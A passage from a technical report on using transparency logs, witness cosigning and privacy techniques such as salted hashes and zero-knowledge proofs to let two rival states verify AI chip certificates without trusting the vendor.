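Privacy made this difficult. A timestamp belongs to one certificate, so sharing it can reveal which website someone visited. Even a checkpoint can identify a user if few other people have it. The draft therefore restricts gossip to recent checkpoints and excludes logs that issue them too often. *AD Review*, written by an IETF area director about the previous version, describes another leak. A browser that collected a timestamp in one place and returned it automatically from another would link the user's two locations. The 2018 version forbids returning timestamps in the background.

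The IETF working group chose experimental status for the draft because it needed more experience with gossip. The draft expired in July 2018.

Other researchers tried to move this work out of browsers. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposes that routers collect the checkpoints that pass through them unencrypted and challenge the log operator to prove they are consistent. The operator can't identify which router sent a challenge, so it can't work out which version of the log to show. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) formally defines the attack and proves that its own gossip protocol resists it.

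Gossip is much easier for two states than for millions of browsers. The states have no browsing history to protect, and they could exchange checkpoints every day at noon over an existing diplomatic channel. The state with the larger log would compute its root at the smaller size and compare it with the other state's root. B could not invent a conflict to embarrass the operator, because it would need the operator's signature on the second checkpoint.

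However, gossip can't reveal that the verifiers saw different logs until they exchange checkpoints. In the example, B might accuse A within an hour of receiving the forged report, long before the next exchange. The two states could reduce this risk by agreeing that the accuser must first send the other state the checkpoint it relied on.

### What browsers do instead

Browsers do not audit logs by requesting an inclusion proof for every timestamp they receive, according to *Preventing transparency log key misuse with confidential computing* (Sachde, 2024). The requests would reduce privacy and probably overwhelm the logs. Browsers rely instead on timestamps from two logs, but Sachde warns that collusion becomes easier as the number of operators grows. He cites a log run by the certificate authority WoSign, whose misbehaviour came to light a year after it issued the timestamp involved.

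Even an auditor that checked every certificate would have to compare its checkpoint with someone else's to detect a split view, because the operator could answer each request with a valid proof from the false version.

The two-log rule could work well for A and B if each ran one of the logs. Both states' verifiers would accept a certificate only if it was in both logs. The rogue certificate x could then fool B only if it was also in A's log, where A would see it. But either state could refuse to add new entries, and the vendor would have to collect two proofs for each certificate.

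### Signatures from witnesses

In witness cosigning, the comparison happens before anyone relies on a checkpoint. Syta, Tamas and colleagues proposed in *Keeping Authorities “Honest or Bust” with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) that a large and diverse group of witnesses should validate and publicly log every statement from an important authority, such as a certificate or software update service. Sigsum's logs use a variant, which the project describes as a proactive gossip protocol built into the log.

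An open specification, *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, sets out the exchange between a log and a witness:

1. The operator signs a new checkpoint and sends it to the witness, with the size of the last checkpoint that the witness signed and a consistency proof from that one.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and compares the stated size with its own record.
3. It checks the consistency proof. If the size has not changed, the root must be identical.
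4. It saves the new checkpoint, then returns a signature that includes the time.

If the operator showed an honest witness root8 and later root8*, the witness would refuse to sign the second. It could also keep the rejected request as evidence of the fraud, because the request contains the operator's signature.

The witness must do the check and the save as one indivisible step. Otherwise it might handle two requests at once, sign both, and record the smaller log size last. The operator could then get the witness to sign a different continuation of the log.

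According to Möller, a witness that signs a tree claims that it has seen the log's operator publish that tree, that it has seen no newer one from that operator, and that the tree contains every entry in any tree the witness signed before. The witness makes no claim about what other witnesses have signed. A new witness has signed nothing, so it will accept whichever version it sees first. A and B should therefore compare its first checkpoint with their own copies before they count its signatures.

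Unlike gossip, witness cosigning lets a verifier reject a false version immediately, without contacting anyone. But the verifier has to trust that enough witnesses are honest, and the log can't publish a usable checkpoint unless enough witnesses are available.

### The public witness network in 2026

Witness cosigning is in use, but much of the public infrastructure is still experimental. Log operators can apply to a public witness network, which publishes lists of logs that witnesses load automatically. As of April 2026, Google was running one witness for development and another for staging, the last stage of testing before full service. It was still preparing its production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the witness may well have bugs and that failures don't alert staff by phone. IPng Networks, an independent operator, runs testing and staging witnesses and promises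 to support the testing one until December 2029. The public infrastructure also includes the 15 ArmoredWitness devices.

Separate witnesses may not be independent of each other. Geomys' staging witness shares a machine with some of the company's own Certificate Transparency logs, so a single break-in could compromise both a log and a witness. A government might also be able to give orders to every witness in its territory. An agreement between rivals should therefore count witnesses by who could control them.

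A and B probably shouldn't depend on volunteers' test servers, but they could reuse the software. Möller's prototype that stores a log's latest state on a TKey also signs each new state, only after checking a consistency proof. Each signature takes about 0.7 seconds, easily fast enough for one log with an hourly checkpoint. He had not yet built the equivalent for a witness.

### How many signatures are enough

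Suppose there are *n* witnesses, and *f* of them collude with the operator and will sign anything. Verifiers accept a checkpoint only if it has at least *k* signatures. Each of the *n* − *f* honest witnesses will sign at most one of two conflicting checkpoints, while each colluder will sign both. The largest number of signatures that the two checkpoints can collect between them is therefore:

(*n* − *f*) + 2*f* = *n* + *f*

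A split view needs *k* signatures on each version, or 2*k* in total. It is impossible if:

2*k* > *n* + *f*

Suppose two of seven witnesses collude with the operator. With a threshold of five, the operator would need ten signatures to get two conflicting versions of the log accepted, but it could get only nine because the five honest witnesses would each sign only one version. With a threshold of four, it would need only eight. It could show one version to two honest witnesses and the other to the remaining three, then have the colluders sign each version. The two versions would have four and five signatures, and verifiers would accept both.

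The result also applies to checkpoints of different sizes, because an honest witness signs only checkpoints from a single growing history.

Designers of distributed databases and blockchains use the same argument to stop a network from approving two conflicting blocks. *FinWhale* (2026) sets its quorum at (*n* + *f* + 1)/2, rounded up, which is the smallest *k* that satisfies the inequality. In *Sharpedo* (2026), a dishonest participant can propose two blocks for the same round, but at most one can get enough votes.

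The colluders can also refuse to sign, and the log can continue without them only if *k* is no greater than *n* − *f*. Combining this with the first condition gives *n* > 3*f*, so a log needs at least seven witnesses to meet both conditions with two colluders.

Small groups of witnesses give less protection than they seem to. An example policy on Möller's Sigsum poster requires signatures from two of three named witnesses. The formula then becomes 4 > 3 + *f*, which is true only if none of them colludes. If one does, the operator can show a different version of the log to each of the two honest witnesses and have the colluding witness sign both, so each version gets two signatures. Sigsum's tools also allow a quorum of "none", in which case witnesses give the verifier no protection.

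Monitors can make up for a low threshold by requiring more signatures than verifiers do. If verifiers need *k* and monitors need *m*, an operator can't keep them on different versions when *k* + *m* > *n* + *f*. In the two-of-three example with one colluder, a monitor would need all three signatures and should treat a failure to get them as a warning. An unfinished passage in the witness specification says that monitors may need more signatures than other users, but leaves the method under discussion.

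### Two blocs that trust only themselves

Now suppose that A and B appoint four witnesses each, and neither trusts the other's witnesses. A must assume that all four of B's witnesses may collude, so *n* = 8 and *f* = 4. The threshold must satisfy 2*k* > 12, so verifiers need at least seven of the eight signatures. B gets the same threshold by assuming that all four of A's witnesses may collude.

The states could instead require three signatures from each bloc. Two conflicting checkpoints would then need six signatures from A's four witnesses. If at most one of the four is disloyal, they can supply only five, whatever B's witnesses do. The same is true for B.

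| Rule for eight witnesses | Colluders needed for a split view | Refusals or failures that halt the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any five | Two | Any four |
| Any six | Four | Any three |
| Any seven | Six | Any two |
| Three from each bloc | Four, two of them in each bloc | Two in the same bloc |

The bloc rule is more practical than a threshold of seven because it tolerates one broken server on each side. It is weaker if a third party can bribe or hack two witnesses in each bloc, but A and B are more worried about each other. Sigsum's policy format already supports such a rule because it arranges witnesses into nested groups, each with its own threshold.

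Under both rules, either state can halt the log by telling two of its witnesses to stop signing. Old inclusion proofs would remain valid, so chips already in the log could still prove their identity, but the vendor couldn't log new chips, firmware repairs or revocations. A could do this to stop B from bringing a shipment of new chips into service, or B could do it to keep a stolen key's revocation out of the log while the key was still useful.

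Neutral witnesses can remove the veto, but only if the states trust them. If a neutral third bloc joins and each checkpoint needs signatures from any two of the three blocs, A can no longer halt the log alone. However, the neutral bloc could sign one version of the log with A's witnesses and another with B's. However many blocs there are, if other states' verifiers accept checkpoints without a signature from A's side, those checkpoints can come from a version that A has never seen.

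A and B could still discourage obstruction. An honest witness that rejects a checkpoint because of a conflict has the operator's signatures to prove the conflict. The agreement could require any witness that refuses to sign to publish such evidence or resume signing within 72 hours. If it did neither, the neutral bloc's signatures could temporarily replace those of the missing bloc, while the two states compared checkpoints directly every day. The state that caused the delay would accept a higher risk of a split view for as long as its witnesses did not sign.

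### Why one witness each is not enough

The simplest way to avoid a veto would be for each state's verifiers to require a signature from that state's witness and no other. Neither state would then have to trust a foreign server.

This doesn't prevent the split view in the example. The operator sends the version without x to A's witness and the version with x to B's. Each witness compares the new checkpoint with the last one it signed, finds that the log has only grown, and signs. The two versions can coexist for years even though both witnesses are honest and make no mistakes.

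If every verifier required both signatures, the operator would need a signature on root8* from A's witness, which would refuse because it had already signed root8. But that rule would again give each state a veto.

The states could instead keep separate witnesses and exchange checkpoints daily. Neither could halt the log, and they would discover a split within about a day. This seems sufficient when A and B are counting chips, because a fraud that needs thousands of rogue keys has to last for months. It is less suitable when A is about to send a decryption key to B's chips. In that case, A could require signatures from both sides before releasing the key, and wait if it can't get them.

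### Who runs the log

With enough independent witnesses, A and B can see the same log even if the operator is dishonest, so even the vendor could run it. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* describes logs for web certificates run by an organisation that also issues them. *CLL* (2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, covers logs whose operator records its own data while outside witnesses check the checkpoints.

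Witnesses can't stop the operator from rejecting or delaying entries, though. The operator can also publish a checkpoint but withhold the entries behind it, since a witness needs only the consistency proof. A and B would then agree on a root without being able to read the certificates.

*Transparency Log Mirrors* specifies a stronger kind of cosigner that solves the last problem. A mirror receives every entry as an upload, checks it against the log's checkpoint and stores it permanently before signing. Its signature means that it has made the entries available. If A and B each ran a mirror and verifiers required both signatures, verifiers would accept a checkpoint only if both states had its entries. The log would also remain readable if the operator disappeared. By default, the specification forbids mirrors from deleting old entries.

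Logs also fail by accident. IPng Networks retired one of its Certificate Transparency logs because of a software bug. A and B would need a way to replace a failed log without letting anyone secretly change its contents. They could both sign the last good checkpoint, make it the first entry of the new log, and keep their copies of the old log.

The log could also run on a computer that can attest to its own software, so that the operator can't misuse the signing key. Sachde suggests doing this with the AMD and Intel features that protect virtual machines in the cloud. But Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, point out that attestation alone doesn't prevent a split view. An operator could run two copies of the approved software with different logs, and both would pass attestation. In their system, each log generates its own key inside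 the protected machine, and users check that the service they rely on writes to the log with that key.

This approach would be partly circular for A and B. They need the log because they don't trust a chip vendor's certificates, but they would rely on another vendor's certificates to secure it. It could still be useful as extra protection against a dishonest operator, as long as the witnesses remained.

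### Old checkpoints

An operator can also hide an entry from A without creating two versions of the log. Suppose B's log has 1,000,001 entries, the last of which is x, and the operator keeps telling A that the log stopped at 1,000,000. A's checkpoint is genuine, and B's is a correct extension of it. Nobody can prove that the operator did anything wrong, because a slow server would look the same.

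Sigsum's developers discussed this problem in *2021 08 31 checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021). They wanted a monitor to discover any entry that a user accepts, and to do so more or less the same day. Sigsum later added the time to each witness's signature, and the general witness specification now requires it.

The time is useful only with enough signatures. A single honest witness may sign an old checkpoint again if it hasn't received a newer one. But with seven witnesses and a threshold of five, any two sets of five signers share at least three witnesses. If at most two collude, at least one of those three is honest. Suppose B accepted a checkpoint before noon, and A now receives one with five signatures dated after noon. An honest witness signed both, and signed A's later, so A's checkpoint must include everything in B's. A therefore has every entry B could have accepted by noon. The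 rule of three from each bloc gives A the same assurance, provided at most one of its own witnesses is disloyal.

A should therefore raise an alarm if it can't get a freshly signed checkpoint within, say, 24 hours. The daily exchange would also help, because A would learn from B that a larger checkpoint existed and could ask B for the missing entries.

Verifiers need fresh checkpoints only for information that may have changed, such as revocations and withdrawn firmware. An inclusion proof from 2027 still shows in 2032 that a certificate is in the log, since nobody can remove it. If A demanded a new checkpoint for every check, any interruption of the log would soon stop A from accepting chips.

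### Verifiers without a connection

Inspectors in B's data centres may not have a network connection, or may not want to use B's. Sigsum's verification tool works offline. It accepts a proof if an approved key signed the message, a log on the user's list signed the checkpoint, enough witnesses cosigned the checkpoint, and the inclusion proof leads to the checkpoint's root. The tool needs only the public keys and the quorum rule, which A can install in advance.

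An even simpler option is for A to load the latest checkpoint from its own copy of the log into its inspectors' device before they leave home. At the data centre, B's computer has to supply an inclusion proof that leads to that checkpoint's root. The device doesn't need to check witness signatures, because A has already done so. An attacker also can't trick it with a false checkpoint signed with old witness keys stolen after their owners stopped guarding them. The inspectors should carry the latest revocation list too, and reject any certificate newer than their checkpoint until they can check it at home.

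A chip that checks its neighbours may go months without an update, so it would have to rely on witness signatures. The rule of three from each bloc requires six signatures, which would take 384 bytes if they were conventional. *tlog cosignature* recommends the much larger ML-DSA-44 signatures for new systems, and six of those would take about 14.5 kilobytes. The chip would also need enough permanent memory to store the largest checkpoint it had accepted, so that B could not restart it and show it an older one.

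## What a log reveals about chipmakers and buyers

Every party that keeps a full copy of the log makes it harder for the operator to cheat, but can also count the entries to learn the vendor's production history. If the vendor logs each batch as it passes its final tests, a competitor with a copy could see, for example, 50,000 new entries appear at once. At $30,000 a chip, it can estimate that the vendor has just made $1.5 billion worth of chips, perhaps weeks before the vendor tells its shareholders. If the competitor also knows how many wafers the vendor bought, it can work out what share of the chips were faulty.

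AMD has one signing key for each product family, so a log of its certificate chains would show a new family as soon as AMD certified the first chip. If a vendor used a separate signing key for 3,000 chips made for one country's armed forces, readers of the log would see a key with 3,000 entries and no matching product on sale.

Logs of website certificates have already leaked this sort of information. Roberts and Levin (2019), in *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent*, searched the website names in logged certificates. They found that the television company Discovery had obtained certificates for addresses containing "samsungtv" eight months before it released an app for Samsung televisions. Other addresses identified more than 4,000 customers of a Microsoft security service. They also used the certificates' issue dates to chart how quickly seven websites were gaining users. Someone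 could chart chip production in a similar way from the dates alone.

An attestation can show who owns a chip, which the chip's identifier alone doesn't. When a chip in B's data centre answers A's nonce, A can look up its certificate in the log and learn the chip's batch, and so roughly when B bought it. After enough checks, A will know how B's purchases have grown. A cloud company's customers could do the same with the machines they rent. If the log also held buyers' signed receipts, readers could learn this without checking the chips.

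### Early warning of a security fix

Firmware has to be in the log before chips or verifiers will accept it, so anyone reading the log can see each repair before it has been installed. If the vendor normally releases firmware once a month, an extra entry in between suggests an urgent fix.

The chip certificates could reveal more, including which component to search for a flaw. Under AMD's design, an update that raises a version number gives every chip a new key, and the vendor might log the new certificates in advance. Readers would then see a million new certificates for old chips, all with a higher version number for the updated component, such as the bootloader. If the vendor also published the firmware image, readers could compare it with the previous one and study the changes.

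State B might be one of those readers. If it has two weeks to install each update, it could use that time to exploit the flaw on its own chips and falsify their reports.

People watch the public logs of website certificates to find targets. APNIC's *Certifiably vulnerable* (2023) describes an experiment with two groups of websites, only one of which had logged certificates. Over IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, the logged group received more than 2,700 packets and the other group received none. Lookups of the sites' addresses surged each time the researchers renewed the certificates.

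The vendor could hide the urgency of a fix by raising the version number every month, even if little had changed. This would add 12 million certificates a year, or about 24 gigabytes, and an urgent fix would have to wait for the next monthly version.

### The dispute over hidden website names

Companies raised similar objections to Certificate Transparency. They asked for redaction, in which the log shows only part of a website's name, so a certificate for top.secret.example.com might appear as ?.secret.example.com. The owner of example.com would still see that a certificate existed under that domain.

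The question became urgent in 2016 because Google had told Symantec to log all its new certificates from 1 June. On 31 March, Sleevi (2016) asked in *Policy Discussion* how much redaction Google's Chrome browser should allow.

Peter Bowen argued that companies shouldn't have to reveal more about their networks just because they want security. He feared that some would leave internal services unencrypted instead. Many companies couldn't issue their own private certificates, because employees bring their own devices and small firms have few technical staff. Symantec's Michael Klieman thought redaction would speed up the adoption of logging and would affect only the organisations that chose it. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction*, a summary of both sides, adds a complaint from makers of internet-connected devices, who did not want to reveal how many devices they had shipped.

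Sleevi answered that outsiders also search for false certificates, and that a redacted name gives them little information. An entry for ?.example.com could be for the company's main website or a test server. Someone who bought the domain later couldn't tell which of its addresses the old certificates covered. The certificate authority would also do the redacting, and logs exist because authorities don't always follow domain owners' wishes. Mozilla also lists the objection that anyone who comes across the full certificate can log it, and nobody can then remove it.

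Andrew Ayer of SSLMate proposed a compromise in which an authority could redact a name only if the domain's owner had published permission in the domain's DNS records. Sleevi liked the idea because it required the owner's explicit consent. But authorities did not have to check those records at the time, and outsiders couldn't verify afterwards that they had.

In May, *Name Redaction* (Sleevi, 2016) announced that Chrome would not accept redacted entries until someone resolved these concerns. Symantec offered redaction to its customers anyway. *Why Chrome 53 is Rejecting Chase Bank's Symantec Certificate* (Ayer) reports that a new version of Chrome then showed a security warning to visitors of a Chase Bank website. Ayer also found redacted certificates at Amazon, FedEx and Goldman Sachs for sites that were probably open to the public and had no need to hide their names. This supports the fear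 that companies would redact out of habit.

The IETF working group removed redaction from the next version of the standard. Minutes from the IETF (2017) record three competing proposals in March. By July, their supporters were no longer active and the IETF had put the work on hold. The working group has since closed. According to Google's guidance, Chrome expects full disclosure of every certificate issued after 30 April 2018, with exceptions for companies' internal sites.

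Redaction would have done little for a chipmaker even if it had succeeded, because hiding names does not change the number of certificates in the log. Mozilla records this point as a reply to the device makers.

### The chipmaker's case and the verifier's case

A chipmaker could object that the log would give competitors a permanent, daily record of its output, all to prevent a fraud it does not intend to commit. It could never withdraw an entry that turned out to be sensitive. Its customers would object too. A cloud company may not want rivals to know how fast it is expanding, and B's government may not want A to know which batches went to its laboratories. Such customers might switch to a competing chipmaker that stayed out of the log. Secrecy can also improve security, since attackers would like to know how many chips still lack a repair. Baker and colleagues favour verification but accept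 that, without restraint, it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power.

A verifier could reply that the vendor is itself under suspicion, so it should not decide what to hide. Each hidden field removes a contradiction that might have exposed a fraud. If military chips were exempt, for example, a dishonest vendor could use the exemption to hide the fact that 5,000 of its logged chips don't exist. Outsiders whom neither state chose can also read an open log, so a third country doesn't have to take either rival's word. These readers may find what the vendor's own search misses, as Google did with Symantec. Some of the secrets may also be worth less than the vendor claims, since large companies already publish their revenue every quarter and two states that limit AI training may have to declare their chip totals anyway.

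These positions are easier to reconcile than the two sides of the web dispute, because A and B need to read the entries but the vendor's competitors do not. Four methods could limit what outsiders learn. All four still let A check that a certificate is in the log, but they have different effects on its other checks:

| Method | What outsiders still learn | Can A check the total? | Can A find duplicates? | Can inspectors choose chips at random? |
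| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salted hashes | The total and the timing | Yes | No | If the vendor reveals the chosen entries |
| Delayed publication | The total and the timing now, the rest later | Yes | After the delay | After the delay |
| A log open only to A and B | A yearly total, unless someone leaks a copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The timing and whatever the vendor proves | Yes | Yes | If the vendor reveals the chosen entries |

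### Salted hashes

The vendor could log a hash of each chip's serial number instead of the number itself, but an ordinary hash would hide very little. In 2014, New York City released records of 173 million taxi trips, with hashes in place of the drivers' and taxis' numbers. StatsChat (2014) explains that only about two million numbers were possible, so anyone could hash them all and look for matches. According to Route Fifty's *How a Software Engineer Deanonymized Data on 173 Million NYC Taxi Trips* (2014), the engineer Vijay Pandurangan did this in less than two hours.

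Hashing an identifier doesn't hide it well if there are few possible values. Suppose a vendor numbers its chips from 000000 to 999999, and a log entry contains *y*, the hash of one chip's number. A competitor can hash each number in turn until one matches. If H(000417) = *y*, the entry is for chip 000417. A laptop could try all million numbers within seconds. The draft *Domain Label Redaction* (Stradling and Messeri, 2017) warns of the same weakness in website names that consist only of digits. AMD's random 8-byte identifiers would be much harder to guess, but a buyer's country would be easy to guess from its hash because there are only about 200 possibilities.

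A salt prevents this guessing. It is a long random number that the vendor includes in the hash:

hidden serial number = H(salt, serial number)

If the salt is 32 bytes long, a competitor cannot try every possibility. The vendor puts the salt in the chip's certificate, so a verifier with the certificate can recompute the hash and match it to the log entry. The hash is called a commitment because the vendor cannot later find a different serial number that fits it. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) proposed using commitments to hide website names.

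The number of entries remains visible. Suppose a small log contains three hidden serial numbers:

H(salt1, 000417), H(salt2, 000418), H(salt3, 000419)

A competitor can't recover any of the serial numbers, but it can see that the vendor made three chips. In the full log, it doesn't have to count the entries, because every checkpoint includes the total.

This also means A can still compare the log's total with the inspectors' count. Eskandarian and colleagues suggest the same check for website owners, who know how many certificates they have ordered. However, A can no longer find duplicates by sorting, because two entries for one chip look unrelated if their salts differ. For random inspections, the vendor would have to reveal the serial number and salt of any entry the inspectors chose. A can still match attestations to entries despite the salts, because B's chips have to give A their certificates.

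To hide the total as well, the vendor could build a separate Merkle tree for each batch and log only its root. Eskandarian and colleagues propose this to keep logs small when websites replace their certificates every day. Each chip would carry one proof that its certificate is in the batch's tree and another that the batch's root is in the log. But A could not tell whether a root covered 50,000 certificates or 55,000, and the extra 5,000 would be enough for B's whole fraud.

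### Delayed publication

Production figures lose much of their commercial value over time. The vendor could log the hashes of its certificates immediately and publish the certificates six months later, after it has announced its results for the period. Inclusion proofs, consistency proofs and witness signatures require only the hashes, so A's verifiers could accept new chips without waiting.

For those six months, though, nobody could search the entries for duplicates or invented identifiers. B could finish a four-month training run on 5,000 hidden chips before A had read any of the false entries. Any delay that applies to A should therefore be much shorter than the time B would need to commit the violation A fears.

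A short delay before public release would suit security fixes. A's experts could receive the new firmware at once, and the public could receive it two weeks later, when every chip should have installed it. Outsiders would still see a new hash on the first day, but they would have no code to study until the public release.

### A log open only to the parties

States A and B could each receive every entry immediately, while everyone else received only a yearly total. Both could then do all their usual checks, including sorting the entries and choosing chips to inspect. Apple's ledger of Google's hardware is also closed to outsiders, but apparently only Apple can read it.

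The main loss is independent scrutiny, because a third country would have no copy of the log to consult if A accused B of using a rogue key. The two states could reduce this problem by publishing the checkpoints. A could then reveal only the disputed entry and its inclusion proof, and outsiders could confirm that the entry had been in the log. The checkpoints would reveal the total number of chips, unless the vendor logged only one root per batch.

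A closed log may leak, and a leak can't be undone. Symantec put redacted entries in a separate log, called Deneb, but Ayer found one of them in two logs that Chrome trusted. Deneb was open to everyone, so anyone could copy its entries elsewhere. Sleevi suggested replacing the signature on each entry so that other logs would reject the copy. A chip vendor could similarly leave its signatures out of the states' copies, which would make a leaked list easier to deny. A would then hold signed evidence only for chips that had presented their certificates.

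Even a closed log lets the two rivals see each other's entries, and A's armed forces may refuse to let B count their chips. Chrome lets a company use undisclosed certificates for internal sites, but only that company's own computers will trust them. A's army could similarly use unlogged chips that only A's verifiers accept. B would have no record of those chips, so it would need another way to confirm that A had not set aside enough of them for a prohibited training run.

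### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Eskandarian and colleagues designed one for a browser that holds a web log's signed promise to include a certificate, but finds the certificate missing from the log. Entries in this design are in time order, so the browser proves that the time of the promise falls between the times of two neighbouring entries, without revealing the certificate or those two entries. On a laptop, the prototype took about five seconds to produce a 333-kilobyte proof and just over two seconds to check it.

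Such a proof shows that the log's operator broke a promise but not which one, and the researchers concede that this could hinder an investigation. They also describe a version that reveals the missing certificate's hash so that other browsers can reject the certificate.

The same mathematical tools could be adapted to prove a total. For each batch, the vendor would log a Pedersen commitment:

C = g^m × h^r

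Here *m* is the number of chips in the batch, *r* is a secret random number, and *g* and *h* are public constants. Multiplying commitments adds the numbers inside them. For batches of 50,000, 20,000 and 30,000 chips:

C1 × C2 × C3 = g^100000 × h^(r1 + r2 + r3)

The vendor reveals the total, 100,000, and the sum of the three random numbers. Anyone can then check the total against the logged commitments without learning the size of any batch. The vendor must also use a range proof to show that no batch has a negative size, because a batch of −5,000 would cancel out 5,000 imaginary chips. A range proof could also show that the total was below an agreed limit without revealing the total. Each chip would also need a proof that its position in the batch was within the committed size. Otherwise the vendor could commit to 50,000 chips and certify 55,000.

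To rule out duplicates, the vendor could sort the hidden identifiers and prove that each was larger than the one before, which takes 999,999 comparisons for a million chips. In the prototype by Eskandarian and colleagues, the part that compares hidden values took about 31 milliseconds and 16 kilobytes per comparison. At that rate, proving all the comparisons would take about eight and a half hours and fill 16 gigabytes. A vendor could manage this once a month. It would also have to prove that the sorted list had the same contents as the log, which would take more time and storage.

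B's 5,000 imaginary chips could still pass both tests, so inspectors would need to pick entries at random and have the vendor reveal their identifiers. If inspectors sampled 3,000 entries, the other 997,000 identifiers could stay secret.
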